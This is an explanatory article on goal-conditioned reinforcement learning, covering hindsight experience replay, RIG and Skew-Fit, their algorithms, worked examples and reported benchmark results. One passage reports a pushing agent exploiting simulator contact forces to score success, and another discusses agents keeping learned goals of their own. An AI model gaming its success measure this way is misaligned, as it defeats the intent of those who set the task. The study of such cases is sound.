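# Hindsight relabeling and self-set goals: do they train an agent that can pursue any goal, and which goal governs it?

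## Goal-conditioned agents and what is disputed about them

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a single system to reach many different goals. The goal is an input that can change from one run to the next. Two techniques supply much of the practice such a system needs. Hindsight relabeling takes an attempt that missed its goal and treats the outcome it reached as if that had been the goal. With self-set goals, the training system makes up its own goals and practises reaching them. Most experiments involve simulated robots, mazes and video games, and the typical task is modest, such as pushing a box to a given spot on a table.

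Researchers disagree about whether training with hindsight relabeling and self-set goals teaches an agent a general skill that works for any goal a user gives it. They also disagree about whether the user's goal is what actually steers the trained agent.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts with an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which responds to them. The state s describes the current situation. For a robot arm at a table with a box on it, the state might list the angle of every joint and the position of the box. The action a is the agent's next move, and the policy π is the rule that picks an action given the state. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. An episode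 is one complete attempt, often with a fixed number of steps. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

Many methods get at the policy indirectly, through a value function. Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. With an accurate Q for the best possible policy there is little left to decide, since the best action is simply the one with the highest value. The standard way to learn that Q, called Q-learning, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them one step at a time. Suppose the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′. The algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s,a) a little way towards

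r + γ · max Q(s′,a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ available next.

Each correction needs only a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The software keeps these in a replay buffer, a large store of past steps, and trains on random samples from it. The formula uses the best next action, whatever the agent actually did next, so steps taken by a worse earlier version of the agent or by a different policy can still improve the current one. This is called off-policy learning, and the best-known form of hindsight relabeling depends on it.

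### The goal as an input

An ordinary policy is trained on a reward that specifies one goal, so an arm that learned to push a box to the left corner needs new training before it can push one to the right. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s,g), takes a goal g as an input along with the state s, and its value function Q(s,a,g) estimates how well action a serves that goal in that state. The goal space is the set of goals the policy can accept, such as positions on the table, images, or sentences.

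A goal here must be defined precisely enough for a program to check whether it has been met. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the best-known form of relabeling, uses two functions. The test f_g(s) equals 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 otherwise, and the map m(s) returns a goal that state s satisfies. If a state is a point (x, y) on a plane and a goal is a value of x alone, then f_g checks whether x = g, and m returns x. In the paper's robot experiments, the goal is a target position for an object, the test allows a fixed margin of error, and m returns the object's position. Neither function depends on the arm's pose. *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car with a target velocity, where the goal is one component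 of a much larger state.

The usual reward is −1 for every step on which the state fails the test and 0 when it passes. The goal m(s) is the achieved goal. It often differs from the commanded goal, which is the goal given to the policy for that episode.

The goal affects which actions the agent picks, but not how the world responds to them. A box slides the same distance under the same shove, whatever the goal. A stored step can therefore be reused in training under a different goal, with the reward recomputed to match. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* that off-policy data normally come from an earlier version of the same policy and so stay fairly close to its current behaviour. Data with swapped goals lose that closeness.

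### From tables to neural networks

*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented DG-learning, an algorithm for agents whose goal keeps changing. A companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, also describes it. One intended use was a delivery robot that receives new destinations. DG-learning keeps a table of DG(s,a,g), the expected number of steps from situation s to goal g when the first move is a, and uses no reward function. After each move, it adjusts the entry towards 1 plus the smallest entry for g in the new situation.

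Kaelbling then added a variant that makes this correction for every possible goal after every move, whichever goal the robot was heading for. So a step towards the post room also improves the estimates for the kitchen. This variant learned to reach changing goals with roughly a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed. The drawback is the size of the table, which has an entry for every combination of situation, move and goal. For a grid of 10,000 squares with four moves, that comes to 400 million entries.

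*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table with neural networks that take both state and goal as input and can estimate values for pairs absent from training. In one test, the system trained on a random half of the possible goals in a small grid world and produced useful values for the other half. A harder test used a maze of four rooms, with all the training goals in three rooms and all the test goals in the fourth. The system had encountered the fourth room's squares as states but never as goals. On a scale where random movement scores 0% and optimal behaviour 100%, the resulting policy scored 24% (± 8). The system therefore generalised well to goals that lay among those it had practised, but much less well, though still better than chance, to a region where it had practised none. Schaul and colleagues openly side-stepped "the thorny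 issue of where goals come from". Later methods such as RIG and Skew-Fit address that issue by having the system generate its own goals.

### Why a yes-or-no reward teaches so little

Suppose someone new to a town is looking for the supermarket without a map. At every corner, a voice on the phone says only "not there yet". A walk that ends one street short gets the same report as a walk in the opposite direction, so the feedback doesn't favour either one.

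A goal-conditioned agent at the start of training is in much the same position. Its moves are nearly random, it rarely satisfies the commanded goal, and an episode with a reward of −1 at every step gives Q no basis for ranking good actions above bad ones. Researchers call such a reward sparse. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) still cites sparse rewards as the reason goal-conditioned tasks are often harder than standard control tasks.

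One remedy is to shape the reward by hand so that it reflects the remaining distance to the goal. This takes expertise. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a brick-stacking robot whose designers had to balance a cost function with five fairly complicated terms. A shaped reward can also mislead the agent, as straight-line distance would mislead someone walking to a shop across a river. Hindsight relabeling keeps the original reward and learns more from each attempt. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who passes the dentist on the way to the supermarket and so finds a way to the dentist without trying.

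### Four meanings of "the agent's goal"

Loose talk of "the agent's goal" runs together four different things. A box-pushing arm is enough to pull them apart.

The commanded goal is the goal given to the agent as input for the current episode, for instance "box at the far right corner". Agents in meta-reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field, don't have one. Their input never includes the task, so they have to infer it from experience (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, *Hindsight Task Relabelling*, 2021).

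Practice goals are the goals the agent trained on, whether a person supplied them, relabeling produced them, or the system generated them. They can differ a good deal from the commands the agent receives later. If the box mostly stayed in the near half of the table during training, relabeling mostly produced goals there, and very few may be in the far corner.

The success measure is the function that sets the reward by measuring how well a state satisfies a goal. In the pushing task of Plappert and colleagues, the box counts as delivered if it is within 5 cm of the target. Small choices in the measure can alter behaviour a lot. Liu and colleagues contrast two setups that give the agent the same command. One rewards the agent for staying at the goal. The other counts only the first arrival, so the best policy may pass straight through the target and never return.

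*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) tests how the measure of success used in training affects performance. The team trained simulated robots on recorded data, without further trial and error. When success in training meant reproducing an entire state, including the gripper and velocities, the robots passed the official test of object placement 24.5% of the time, averaged over the manipulation tasks and five learning algorithms. The team then trained on many partial measures, each of which checked only some of the variables, and told the system which ones counted. The average rose to 55% with the same data and algorithms.

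Finally, the governing goal is the goal that best predicts what the agent does, including in situations unlike training. This behavioural definition resembles an approach that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reviews, in which an observer posits a utility function, a score for outcomes, and checks how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. One known weakness of this approach is that an agent that is mistaken about the room can seem to be pursuing a different goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That objection is strongest against claims about what an agent is "really" after. An experiment can still answer the narrower question of which candidate goal best predicts the next fifty episodes, at least among the candidates someone thought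 to include.

The four often agree during training, and when they do, behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. If a user tells the arm to move the box to the far corner and it leaves the box in the middle of the table, the arm may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but something other than the command is determining what it does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to tell these cases apart by comparing an agent's performance with what it would have achieved by using its capabilities fully. By that standard, an arm that uses its capabilities fully but still fails is fully directed at the task.

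### The two disputes

The hopeful view of competence is that practice on achieved and self-set goals builds retargetable competence, meaning skill that a user can direct at a new goal by changing the input, without retraining. Matthews and colleagues describe the field as a promising route to "general and steerable policies". Vélez García and colleagues provide some support, since one of their trained models could switch between placing a cube, turning it, holding it in the air and positioning the arm itself. The sceptical view is that the skill is limited to what the agent practised and what its goal space can express. The same model struggled when the goal was the cube's full pose, its position and orientation together, and Schaul and colleagues reported an early case of weak transfer, to the fourth room of their maze. The goal space is a separate limit because a user cannot command a goal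 that the input cannot encode, however much the agent has practised. Matthews and colleagues observe that most benchmarks define goals as target states or observations, whereas a great many different states would satisfy "fold the laundry".

The dispute over which goal governs an agent assumes that the agent can do what the user asks. One camp holds that such an agent pursues whatever goal it is given. Training rewarded it for reaching a wide range of goals, so a policy that ignored the input would have scored badly, and if the agent practised those goals evenly, training favoured none of them. The other camp holds that training leaves an agent with goals of its own, fixed in its weights, which show when the command is ambiguous or the surroundings are unfamiliar. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found largely consistent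 preferences of this kind in maze agents that had to choose between objects in pairings absent from their training. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted through a second. However, those agents took no goal as input, so the experiment does not show whether a command would have overridden their learned preferences.

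## The case for learning from outcomes reached by accident

Andrychowicz and colleagues explain hindsight experience replay (HER) with an example from hockey. A beginner shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm would learn little from the attempt except that these movements don't score. HER also trains the agent on the fact that the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. A player who remembers which movements sent the puck where will, after enough misses, know how to hit many places. The hopeful view of competence is that agents in general can learn to reach many goals this way.

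### How the algorithm works

HER is an add-on for any off-policy algorithm. It changes what goes into the replay buffer and leaves the rest of the training alone. One round goes like this:

1. The program draws a starting state and a commanded goal g. The agent acts for a full episode, with some random moves mixed in so that it tries new things.
2. The program goes back over the episode and stores every step together with g and the reward for g.
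3. For each step, it picks one or more goals g′ that the agent achieved during the episode. The simplest version uses only m(s_T), the goal that the final state satisfies.
4. It recomputes the step's reward as if g′ had been the aim, and stores a copy of the step with g′ in place of g.
5. It trains the value function and the policy on random samples from the buffer, originals and copies alike. Then a new episode begins.

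The relabeled copies are valid because the goal affects only which action the agent chooses, not what that action leads to, and an off-policy algorithm can learn from actions chosen for a different goal. The argument is weaker where luck affects the outcome, because choosing the goal afterwards favours steps that reached it by luck.

### A worked example with four bits

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried HER on a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target. In a four-bit example, the agent starts at 0000 with a commanded goal of 1111, and the example ends after it flips bit 1 and then bit 3.

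| Move | State before | State after | Reward for goal 1111 | Reward for goal 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip bit 1 | 0000 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 3 | 1000 | 1010 | −1 | 0 |

With the commanded goal, both rewards are −1. If the agent never gets any other reward, then at the paper's discount factor of 0.98 it learns to value every flip at −1 − 0.98 − 0.98² − …, which equals −50.

Relabeling with 1010, the state the agent reached, turns the rewards into −1 and 0. Training now raises the estimate for flipping bit 3 in state 1000 when the goal is 1010. Later updates pass part of that increase back to the estimate for the first flip. These updates don't directly train the estimates for 1111, but a single neural network computes the values for all goals, so what it learns about one goal can improve its estimates for others.

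In the full experiment, the team trained DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, with and without HER. Plain DQN solved the problem only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 states. With HER, it easily solved 50 bits, or about a million billion states. The team points out that rewarding the agent for visiting unfamiliar states wouldn't have helped plain DQN at that size, because there are far too many states to visit.

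The 50-bit result also supports one of the paper's two claims about generality, that an agent can learn to reach a goal it has never observed. The agent succeeds at 50 bits even though nearly every target is one it has never reached before, since a run at the paper's training settings visits at most tens of millions of states.

This may not carry over fully to other problems. In the bit problem, one rule, "flip any bit that doesn't match the target", works for every goal. In the maze used by Schaul and colleagues, an agent that had practised no goals in the fourth room did much worse when sent there.

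### Pushing, sliding and lifting

The main experiments used a simulated Fetch robot, an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm must push a box to a target on the table with its fingers locked. In sliding, the target lies out of reach on a long slippery table, so the arm must hit a puck just hard enough for friction to stop it there. In pick-and-place, the target is in the air. An episode lasts 50 moves and succeeds if the object ends within 7 cm of the target, or within 20 cm for sliding.

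The team combined HER with DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), an off-policy algorithm for continuous movements that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate Q. Neither DDPG alone nor DQN solved any of the three tasks. DDPG with a bonus for reaching rarely visited states made some progress on sliding and none on the others. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. Training took about two and a half hours on eight processor cores for pushing and pick-and-place, and six hours for sliding.

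These results depend partly on which achieved goals go into the copies. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four strategies:

- **Final** uses the goal achieved at the end of the episode.
- **Future** uses k goals that the agent achieved later in the same episode than the step in question.
- **Episode** uses k goals achieved at any point in the same episode.
- **Random** uses k goals achieved at any point in training so far.

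Every strategy except random solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly. The future strategy with k = 4 or k = 8 did best overall, and only the future strategy came close to perfect on sliding. The team concludes that the most useful goals for a step are the ones the agent will soon achieve. A goal from an unrelated episode mostly adds more rewards of −1, which the agent already has plenty of.

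The number k also sets the mix of data. The buffer holds k hindsight copies of each original step, so these copies make up 80% of the buffer at k = 4 and 89% at k = 8. Performance fell when k went above 8, which the team attributes to too little ordinary data remaining. Only the ordinary steps carry the goals a user would command, including those the agent has yet to reach.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then tried replacing the yes-or-no reward with several rewards based on the object's distance from the target. With these rewards, neither plain DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any of the tasks. The researchers suggest this is partly because reducing the distance on average is a different objective from having the box within the margin at the end. They also suggest that because a distance reward penalizes the agent for moving the box the wrong way, an agent that can't yet control the box well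 may learn not to touch it, as some of theirs did.

The team moved the pick-and-place policy to a physical Fetch robot, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts. The policy had trained on exact box positions and couldn't cope with small errors in the camera's estimate. After retraining with random noise of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. Five attempts is a small sample. The camera also located the box only once, after which the policy controlled a simulated arm and the real arm copied its joint angles. The test is therefore good evidence that the learned movements work on hardware, but it doesn't show whether the policy could adjust if the real box slipped.

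### Many goals for the sake of one

The paper's other claim about generality is that training on many goals helps even when only one matters. Andrychowicz and colleagues reran the three tasks with the same goal in every episode. HER still did much better than plain DDPG, but it learned faster when the goal varied. They therefore advise training on many goals even if the user cares about only one. If they are right, generality requires no extra training, because training on many goals is also the faster way to produce a specialist.

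A reviewer for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, was less sure of this. The two sets of runs measured success on different goals, and the fixed goal may have been a hard one. A fair test needs to measure success on the same goal in both conditions.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran tests of that kind in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers often fine-tune these models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares a group of attempts at the same instruction and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt fails, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from the group.

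Xu and colleagues use a second model to describe what the robot accomplished in the video of a failed attempt, or to report that it accomplished nothing. They then treat the description as a new instruction, score the whole group of attempts against it, and train on the result alongside the original task.

The starting model never succeeded at one simulated task, "close the microwave". Its failures included putting a mug in the microwave and pulling the door open. Training with GRPO alone left the success rate at zero, while adding relabeling raised it to 60% by the sixtieth training step. On a physical arm, relabeling raised success on the target task from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO alone. On a set of altered simulated tasks, relabeling matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. Taking more training steps on the same attempts, without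 relabeling, didn't close the gap.

Matthews and colleagues got less encouraging results in Craftax, a video game with crafting and dungeons that generates a new world for every episode. They varied the number of goals an agent practised. One of their agents used PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from the commanded goal. Its average success fell steadily as the number of goals grew, as did its success on most individual goals.

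Crafting a stone pickaxe was an exception, since success at it rose as the team added other goals. The comparison is fair because every set included the pickaxe goal. They suggest that some of the added goals led the agent to places and materials that a pickaxe requires. Extra goals can therefore help with a target that is moderately hard and has useful intermediate steps, but they don't help with every goal. The effect of adding goals also depends on the algorithm. A method that learns about all goals from every step kept its average performance steady beyond about 150 goals.

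### The help it needed

For the pick-and-place task, the team recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box, and began half of the training episodes from there. At first they couldn't train any policy for the task without that state, but they later found that they could if some of the targets lay on the table. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) reports that HER on its own always failed at the task without the recorded grasp and with targets in the air.

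The likely reason is that if the arm never lifts the box, every episode ends with the box on the table, and relabeling produces only goals on the table. With HER, the agent can learn from an accidental outcome only after reaching it. In *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, Zhang and Stadie (2022) tracked the share of episodes in similar robot tasks in which the achieved goal at the end differs from the one at the start. In pushing, that is the share in which the box has moved. This share often rose before the success rate did.

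People also chose the goal space. Andrychowicz and colleagues defined goals as object positions and gave the policy the relevant positions directly. Another NIPS reviewer worried that much of the method's power came from such choices. The reviewer argued that teaching a robot to kick a ball into a goal would probably require a designer to set up intermediate goals for reaching the ball, touching it and aiming it.

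A designer who knows those intermediate goals could also use them for potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus for progress without changing which policy is best. The reviewer asked which technique would do better with the same knowledge. The paper's experiments don't show this, because its distance rewards replaced the yes-or-no reward instead of adding to it. Xu and colleagues later found that relabeling did better than a learned reward for progress on the commanded task. This is some evidence for HER, though it comes from a different kind of robot training.

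Even a simple success measure had to be corrected. In the pushing task, the agent learned to press the box into the table so that the simulator's contact forces pushed it out onto the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues stopped this by adding a penalty for overlapping objects.

### Relabeling as self-imitation

Another way to understand why HER works is that any episode demonstrates, perhaps poorly, how to reach the state where it ended. An agent that trains on relabeled episodes therefore learns from its own actions as if they were an expert's. The most literal version of this approach is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to repeat the recorded action given the state and the achieved goal, and needs no value function.

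Zhang and Stadie worked out how far HER fits this description. Let s′ be the state right after an action, s⁺ a state that the agent reached at some later point, and Q′ the expected estimate, for goal s⁺, once the action is over. They prove that Q-learning with HER's rewards of −1 and 0 is a special case of minimising the average of

½ · (Q(s,a,s⁺) + 1 − γQ′)² − (1 − γ) · Q(s,a,s′),

leaving out a constant. The squared part is smallest when Q equals −1 + γQ′, which is the usual correction for a step that hasn't reached its goal. Zhang and Stadie obtain the same term from an imitation objective, in which the agent tries to match the combinations of states, actions and later outcomes in its own past.

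The remaining part raises the value of each action for reaching the state directly after it. That credit is always safe, even when the whole route was indirect. Someone who wandered to the dentist by way of the park shouldn't copy the whole walk, but each step was a good way to reach the place it led to. Q-learning can join such steps into a shorter route than any the agent has taken. Plain imitation treats the old route as the best one, which also discourages exploration.

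Zhang and Stadie compared the approaches on five simulated tasks in which the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. The table gives the success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Four rooms | Lunar lander | Pushing a puck | Opening a door | Turning a valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on relabeled data | 78.3 | 50.0 | 44.7 | 19.1 | 16.8 |
| HER | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 83.8 | 20.2 |
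| HER plus cloning of every action | 82.9 | 35.3 | 52.6 | 76.4 | 16.9 |
| HER plus cloning of selected actions | 96.3 | 57.6 | 66.0 | 88.6 | 27.9 |

Results varied by several points between runs, so the small gaps mean little, but the overall pattern is clear enough. HER did at least as well as cloning on all five tasks and far better at opening a door. Adding indiscriminate cloning to HER lowered the average on every task. Cloning helped only when the agent copied just the actions that its own value estimates indicated had brought it sufficiently closer to the goal. This selective version had the highest average on every task.

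HER's value function matters to the dispute over competence because it gives the agent a way to improve on its past behavior. An agent that merely repeated its past could reach only the outcomes it had already reached, by the routes it had already taken.

The same analysis explains why the choice of reward values can matter. On three Fetch robot tasks, Zhang and Stadie found that learning succeeded with rewards of −1 and 0 but not with 0 and 1, although the two pairs seem to carry the same information. With −1 and 0, the value can be read as the negative of the number of steps left. Switching to 0 and 1 raises every value by as much as 1/(1 − γ), and in these tasks the larger numbers eventually made training diverge. The choice made much less difference in the five tasks of the table.

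### HER in 2025 and 2026

HER remains the usual starting point for new methods, many of which try to learn more from the same stored experience. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds two training objectives to an ordinary off-policy algorithm with HER. The first trains the policy to clone relabeled actions. The second samples goals that the agent achieved in the same episode and uses a slightly older copy of the policy to predict the actions it would take towards each. It then trains the current policy, given the commanded goal, to move closer to the mixture of those actions.

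Places the agent can already reach may lie on the way to one it can't. If the agent has never got from its current state to the commanded goal, cloning provides no action, but the mixture still does. The team's theory assumes that all states satisfying a goal are about equally good starting points for reaching other goals. That is plausible for a robot at a given spot in a maze, which can always turn around, but less so for a box that has come to rest in a corner.

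Lei and colleagues report that GCHR scored 60.5% on pushing, against 10.2% for DDPG with HER, 35.4% against 15.3% on pick-and-place, and 75.5% against 23.4% on moving a simulated hand's fingertips to set positions. GCHR uses SAC instead of DDPG, but SAC with HER scored no better than DDPG with HER on these tasks, so the base algorithm doesn't explain the difference.

The low pushing figure for HER contrasts with the near-perfect result of 2017, and probably reflects a short training run. The team reports elsewhere that GCHR reached 99.5% on the same task after training. The gain is therefore mostly in speed. The team found that GCHR needed about 4,000 training samples to reach 45% success on pushing, while HER needed over 6,000. GCHR was much less successful on the hardest tasks, such as rotating a block around several axes at once.

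The team removed one component at a time and found that the mixture mattered more than the cloning. This fits Zhang and Stadie's results and the claim in the title of *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022), which Lei and colleagues cite in criticising methods that only copy past behaviour.

Other work changes which episodes the agent replays. In *ACDC*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) score each stored episode on how varied its achieved goals are (diversity) and how close it came to the commanded goal (quality). Diversity counts more early in training, then the weight on quality grows, and it grows faster once the agent succeeds often. A separate network learns to pick the episodes that score well at the current stage. The team reports faster learning and higher final success than with earlier ways of selecting experience for HER.

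Matthews and colleagues go further: instead of selecting goals, their method, LEO (Learning Everything all at Once), updates every goal after every step, an idea that goes back to Kaelbling. Relabeling each step for every goal would be far too slow, so the network takes only the state as input and outputs a value for every pair of goal and action in one pass. With 512 goals, this ran 34% slower than learning about a single goal and 264 times faster than relabeling for each goal in turn.

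On the full Craftax game, HER improved only marginally on learning from commanded goals alone, while LEO did much better. But HER beat LEO in a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, and the two methods performed about equally in the larger of two mazes for a simulated four-legged robot.

LEO has to spread its capacity over all goals at once, so the team also trained it alongside an ordinary goal-conditioned network that concentrates on the commanded goal. For example, the ordinary network by itself never learned to collect coal. LEO learned roughly how to do it early on, from steps in which the agent may have been pursuing another goal. The agent could then occasionally collect coal on command, and the ordinary network learned from those successes until it became better at it than LEO.

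Even so, a billion steps of training left many of the listed goals unachieved. One version of the combined system made a stone pickaxe on command 87% of the time and collected coal 57% of the time, but it had a 0% success rate at making an iron pickaxe or reaching any dungeon level below the first.

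## The case for practising on self-made goals

Relabeling can draw only on outcomes the agent has already reached, and nothing in the method prompts the agent to try for others. Each episode also needs a commanded goal, which the researchers in the original HER experiments drew from a range they had fixed in advance. RIG, Skew-Fit and related methods instead use a goal proposer, a part of the training system that generates practice goals. The reasoning is that nobody knows what users will ask for later, so the agent should practise on as much as it can reach. The hard part is building a proposer whose goals are both varied and possible.

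### RIG and its imagined goals

A user can conveniently specify a goal with a picture by photographing the table as it ought to look. Picture goals are harder for a proposer to generate, because pixels drawn at random almost always produce static, which no robot can practise reaching.

In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) got round this with a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder, a neural network, compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the latent. Training also pulls the latents towards a bell-shaped distribution, so a random draw from that distribution usually corresponds to a plausible image.

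RIG, short for reinforcement learning with imagined goals, puts this one model to three uses. The encoder turns every camera image into a latent z, and the policy works from z alone, so it doesn't have to learn to see and to move at the same time. The VAE also supplies the practice goals: before each episode, the program draws a random latent z_g and passes it to the policy. And the VAE provides the success measure. The reward at each step is

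r = −‖z − z_g‖,

the negative of the distance between the latent for the current image and the latent for the goal. Distance between raw pixels would be much less informative. A puck that has slid slightly more than its own width changes just as many pixels as one that has crossed the whole table.

In the published method, the first images come from a random policy. The VAE then keeps training on new images as the agent improves, because a better policy reaches places the early images didn't show.

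RIG also relabels its stored steps. Half of the replacement goals are states the agent reached later in the same episode, as in HER's future strategy, and the other half are newly sampled random latents unrelated to the episode. These unrelated goals are of little use to HER, but with RIG's distance reward the agent can learn something from any goal, because some moves bring it closer and others don't.

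Nair and colleagues tested these parts separately on a simulated pushing task. Either kind of relabeling alone did significantly better than none, and the mixture did best by a large margin. Latent distance led to faster learning than pixel distance. It also clearly beat a score based on the log-probability of the goal under the encoder, even though that score has a stronger theoretical justification. They suspect that the log-probability score sometimes produced enormous rewards, which made learning harder.

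Another test varied the number of objects. A policy that takes two puck positions as input has no natural way to handle one puck or none, but an image has the same number of pixels however many pucks are on the table. The team trained with two pucks in every episode, then tested with zero, one or two, and performance didn't drop.

On a physical Sawyer arm, RIG learned to reach positions after about an hour of practice and to push a puck after about 25,000 steps. Over 15 test runs, the puck ended 4.5 cm (± 2.5) from its target, compared with 14.9 cm (± 5.4) for the HER baseline. Most of the difference probably comes from the VAE's encoding and success measure, since the baseline used raw images with pixel distance as its reward. The gap is therefore not a fair measure of HER's relabeling, which RIG also uses for half of its own relabeling.

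The simulations provide better evidence for self-made goals. The baselines practised on real images from the same distribution as the test goals, while RIG practised only on goals it generated. RIG still beat the baselines, and on reaching and pushing it came close to an agent with access to the objects' true positions.

RIG's weakness is that its proposer imitates what the agent has already seen. If a door was shut in nearly every image, nearly every practice goal shows a shut door, and practising those goals produces more images of shut doors. The original experiments partly avoided this problem. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports that RIG's VAE was trained beforehand on images sampled uniformly from each environment's states, which an agent in an unfamiliar place would not have.

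### What Skew-Fit optimises

Skew-Fit gives extra weight to rare states instead of using the head start. Pong and colleagues derive it from a general statement of what an agent should learn before anyone gives it a task.

Such an agent should end its episodes in as many different states as it can. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how unpredictable something is, so an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 and four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2. If S is the state in which an episode ends, the first aim is therefore a high H(S).

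Aimless wandering can achieve that too, however, and a user needs to be able to decide where the agent ends up. For any given goal G there should be little doubt about the final state. The second aim is therefore a low H(S|G), the entropy of S that remains for someone who knows G. Together the two aims give

I(S;G) = H(S) − H(S|G),

which is the mutual information between final states and goals. Suppose a robot in a house receives the names of four rooms equally often. If it always goes to the room named, H(S) is 2, H(S|G) is 0, and the score is 2 bits. If it ignores the name and picks a room at random, it visits the rooms just as evenly, but H(S|G) is now 2 as well and the score is 0.

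Raising H(S) directly is generally intractable, since it depends on everything the policy does in the environment. There is a way round. The entropy of the pair (S, G) equals H(G) + H(S|G), and it also equals H(S) + H(G|S). Setting these equal and rearranging gives

H(S) − H(S|G) = H(G) − H(G|S).

The right-hand side splits the work in two. H(G) is high when the practice goals are varied, which is the proposer's job. H(G|S) is low when an observer could infer the goal from where the agent ended up, which is the policy's job, and it is 0 if the agent always reaches its goal. (It would also be 0 for a robot that always went to the kitchen when told "bedroom" and the other way round. In practice the distance reward rules that out.)

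### Making rare states common

For the policy's half of the work, Pong and colleagues simply use RIG. Skew-Fit itself is a loop that makes the proposer's goals more varied:

1. The agent pursues goals drawn from the current proposer q, and the program stores the states it visits.
2. Each visited state s gets the weight q(s)^α, where q(s) is the probability that the proposer assigns to s, and α is a negative number. The rarer the state, the larger the weight.
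3. The program draws a new sample of states in proportion to these weights.
4. It refits the proposer to the new sample, and the next round begins.

Suppose an agent has found a door shut in 80% of its images, ajar in 15% and wide open in 5%, and that q matches these frequencies exactly. At α = −0.5, the weights are about 1.12, 2.58 and 4.47. Multiplying each weight by its frequency gives 0.89, 0.39 and 0.22, and dividing by their sum gives shares of about 59%, 26% and 15%. At α = −1, each weight is one over the frequency, so the two cancel and every state gets the same share.

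| Door | Share of visits | Share of practice goals at α = −0.5 | Share of practice goals at α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Ajar | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Wide open | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

If the agent then reached all these goals, a second round at α = −0.5 would bring the shares to about 0.46, 0.30 and 0.23. This gentler setting reaches the same distribution more slowly, but it relies less on q, which in practice is only a rough estimate. The team used −0.5 for its door tasks and −1 for pushing and lifting, and in most cases did not reweight for the first 5,000 steps, when the estimates were worst.

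Reweighting alone can't add a state that the agent has never visited. If the door has a cat flap and no image shows the flap open, there is no such image to give more weight. New states have to come from stray movements, or from a goal proposer that happens to generate something slightly beyond its data. Skew-Fit can send the agent more often to states it has rarely visited, where a stray movement has a better chance of leading somewhere new.

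Pong and colleagues prove that the loop makes the proposer uniform over all valid states in the long run, even if nobody could have listed those states beforehand. The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes full support, which means that every valid state has some chance of turning up in each round, so it assumes away the problem of the unopened cat flap. It also assumes unlimited samples, and that the states the agent reaches are at least as varied as its goals. Without that last assumption, as Pong and colleagues point out, a policy could ignore the goals and stay in one place, and an untrained policy may do something close to that.

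The theorem covers a poor proposer paired with a competent policy, because a negative α close enough to zero still makes the sample more varied as long as q's log-probabilities correlate positively with the true ones. Whether the proposer and policy can learn together from scratch is an empirical question.

### Mazes, lifting and a real door

The team's first test kept the theorem's assumption that the policy is competent. In a simulated building with four rooms, a nearly perfect policy went to each goal the proposer set, with a little noise. With α = 0, meaning no reweighting, the goals stayed mostly near the starting corner. With α = −1, they soon spread almost evenly over all four rooms.

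In the next experiment, a simulated four-legged robot in a labyrinth had to learn to walk to its goals while the proposer was still learning to set them. Skew-Fit was the only method to make significant progress. Competing ways of choosing goals, including HER's relabeling, mostly set them close to the start. Skew-Fit used α = −2.5 here, outside the range of −1 to 0 that the simplest version of the proof covers, so the theory doesn't directly explain this success.

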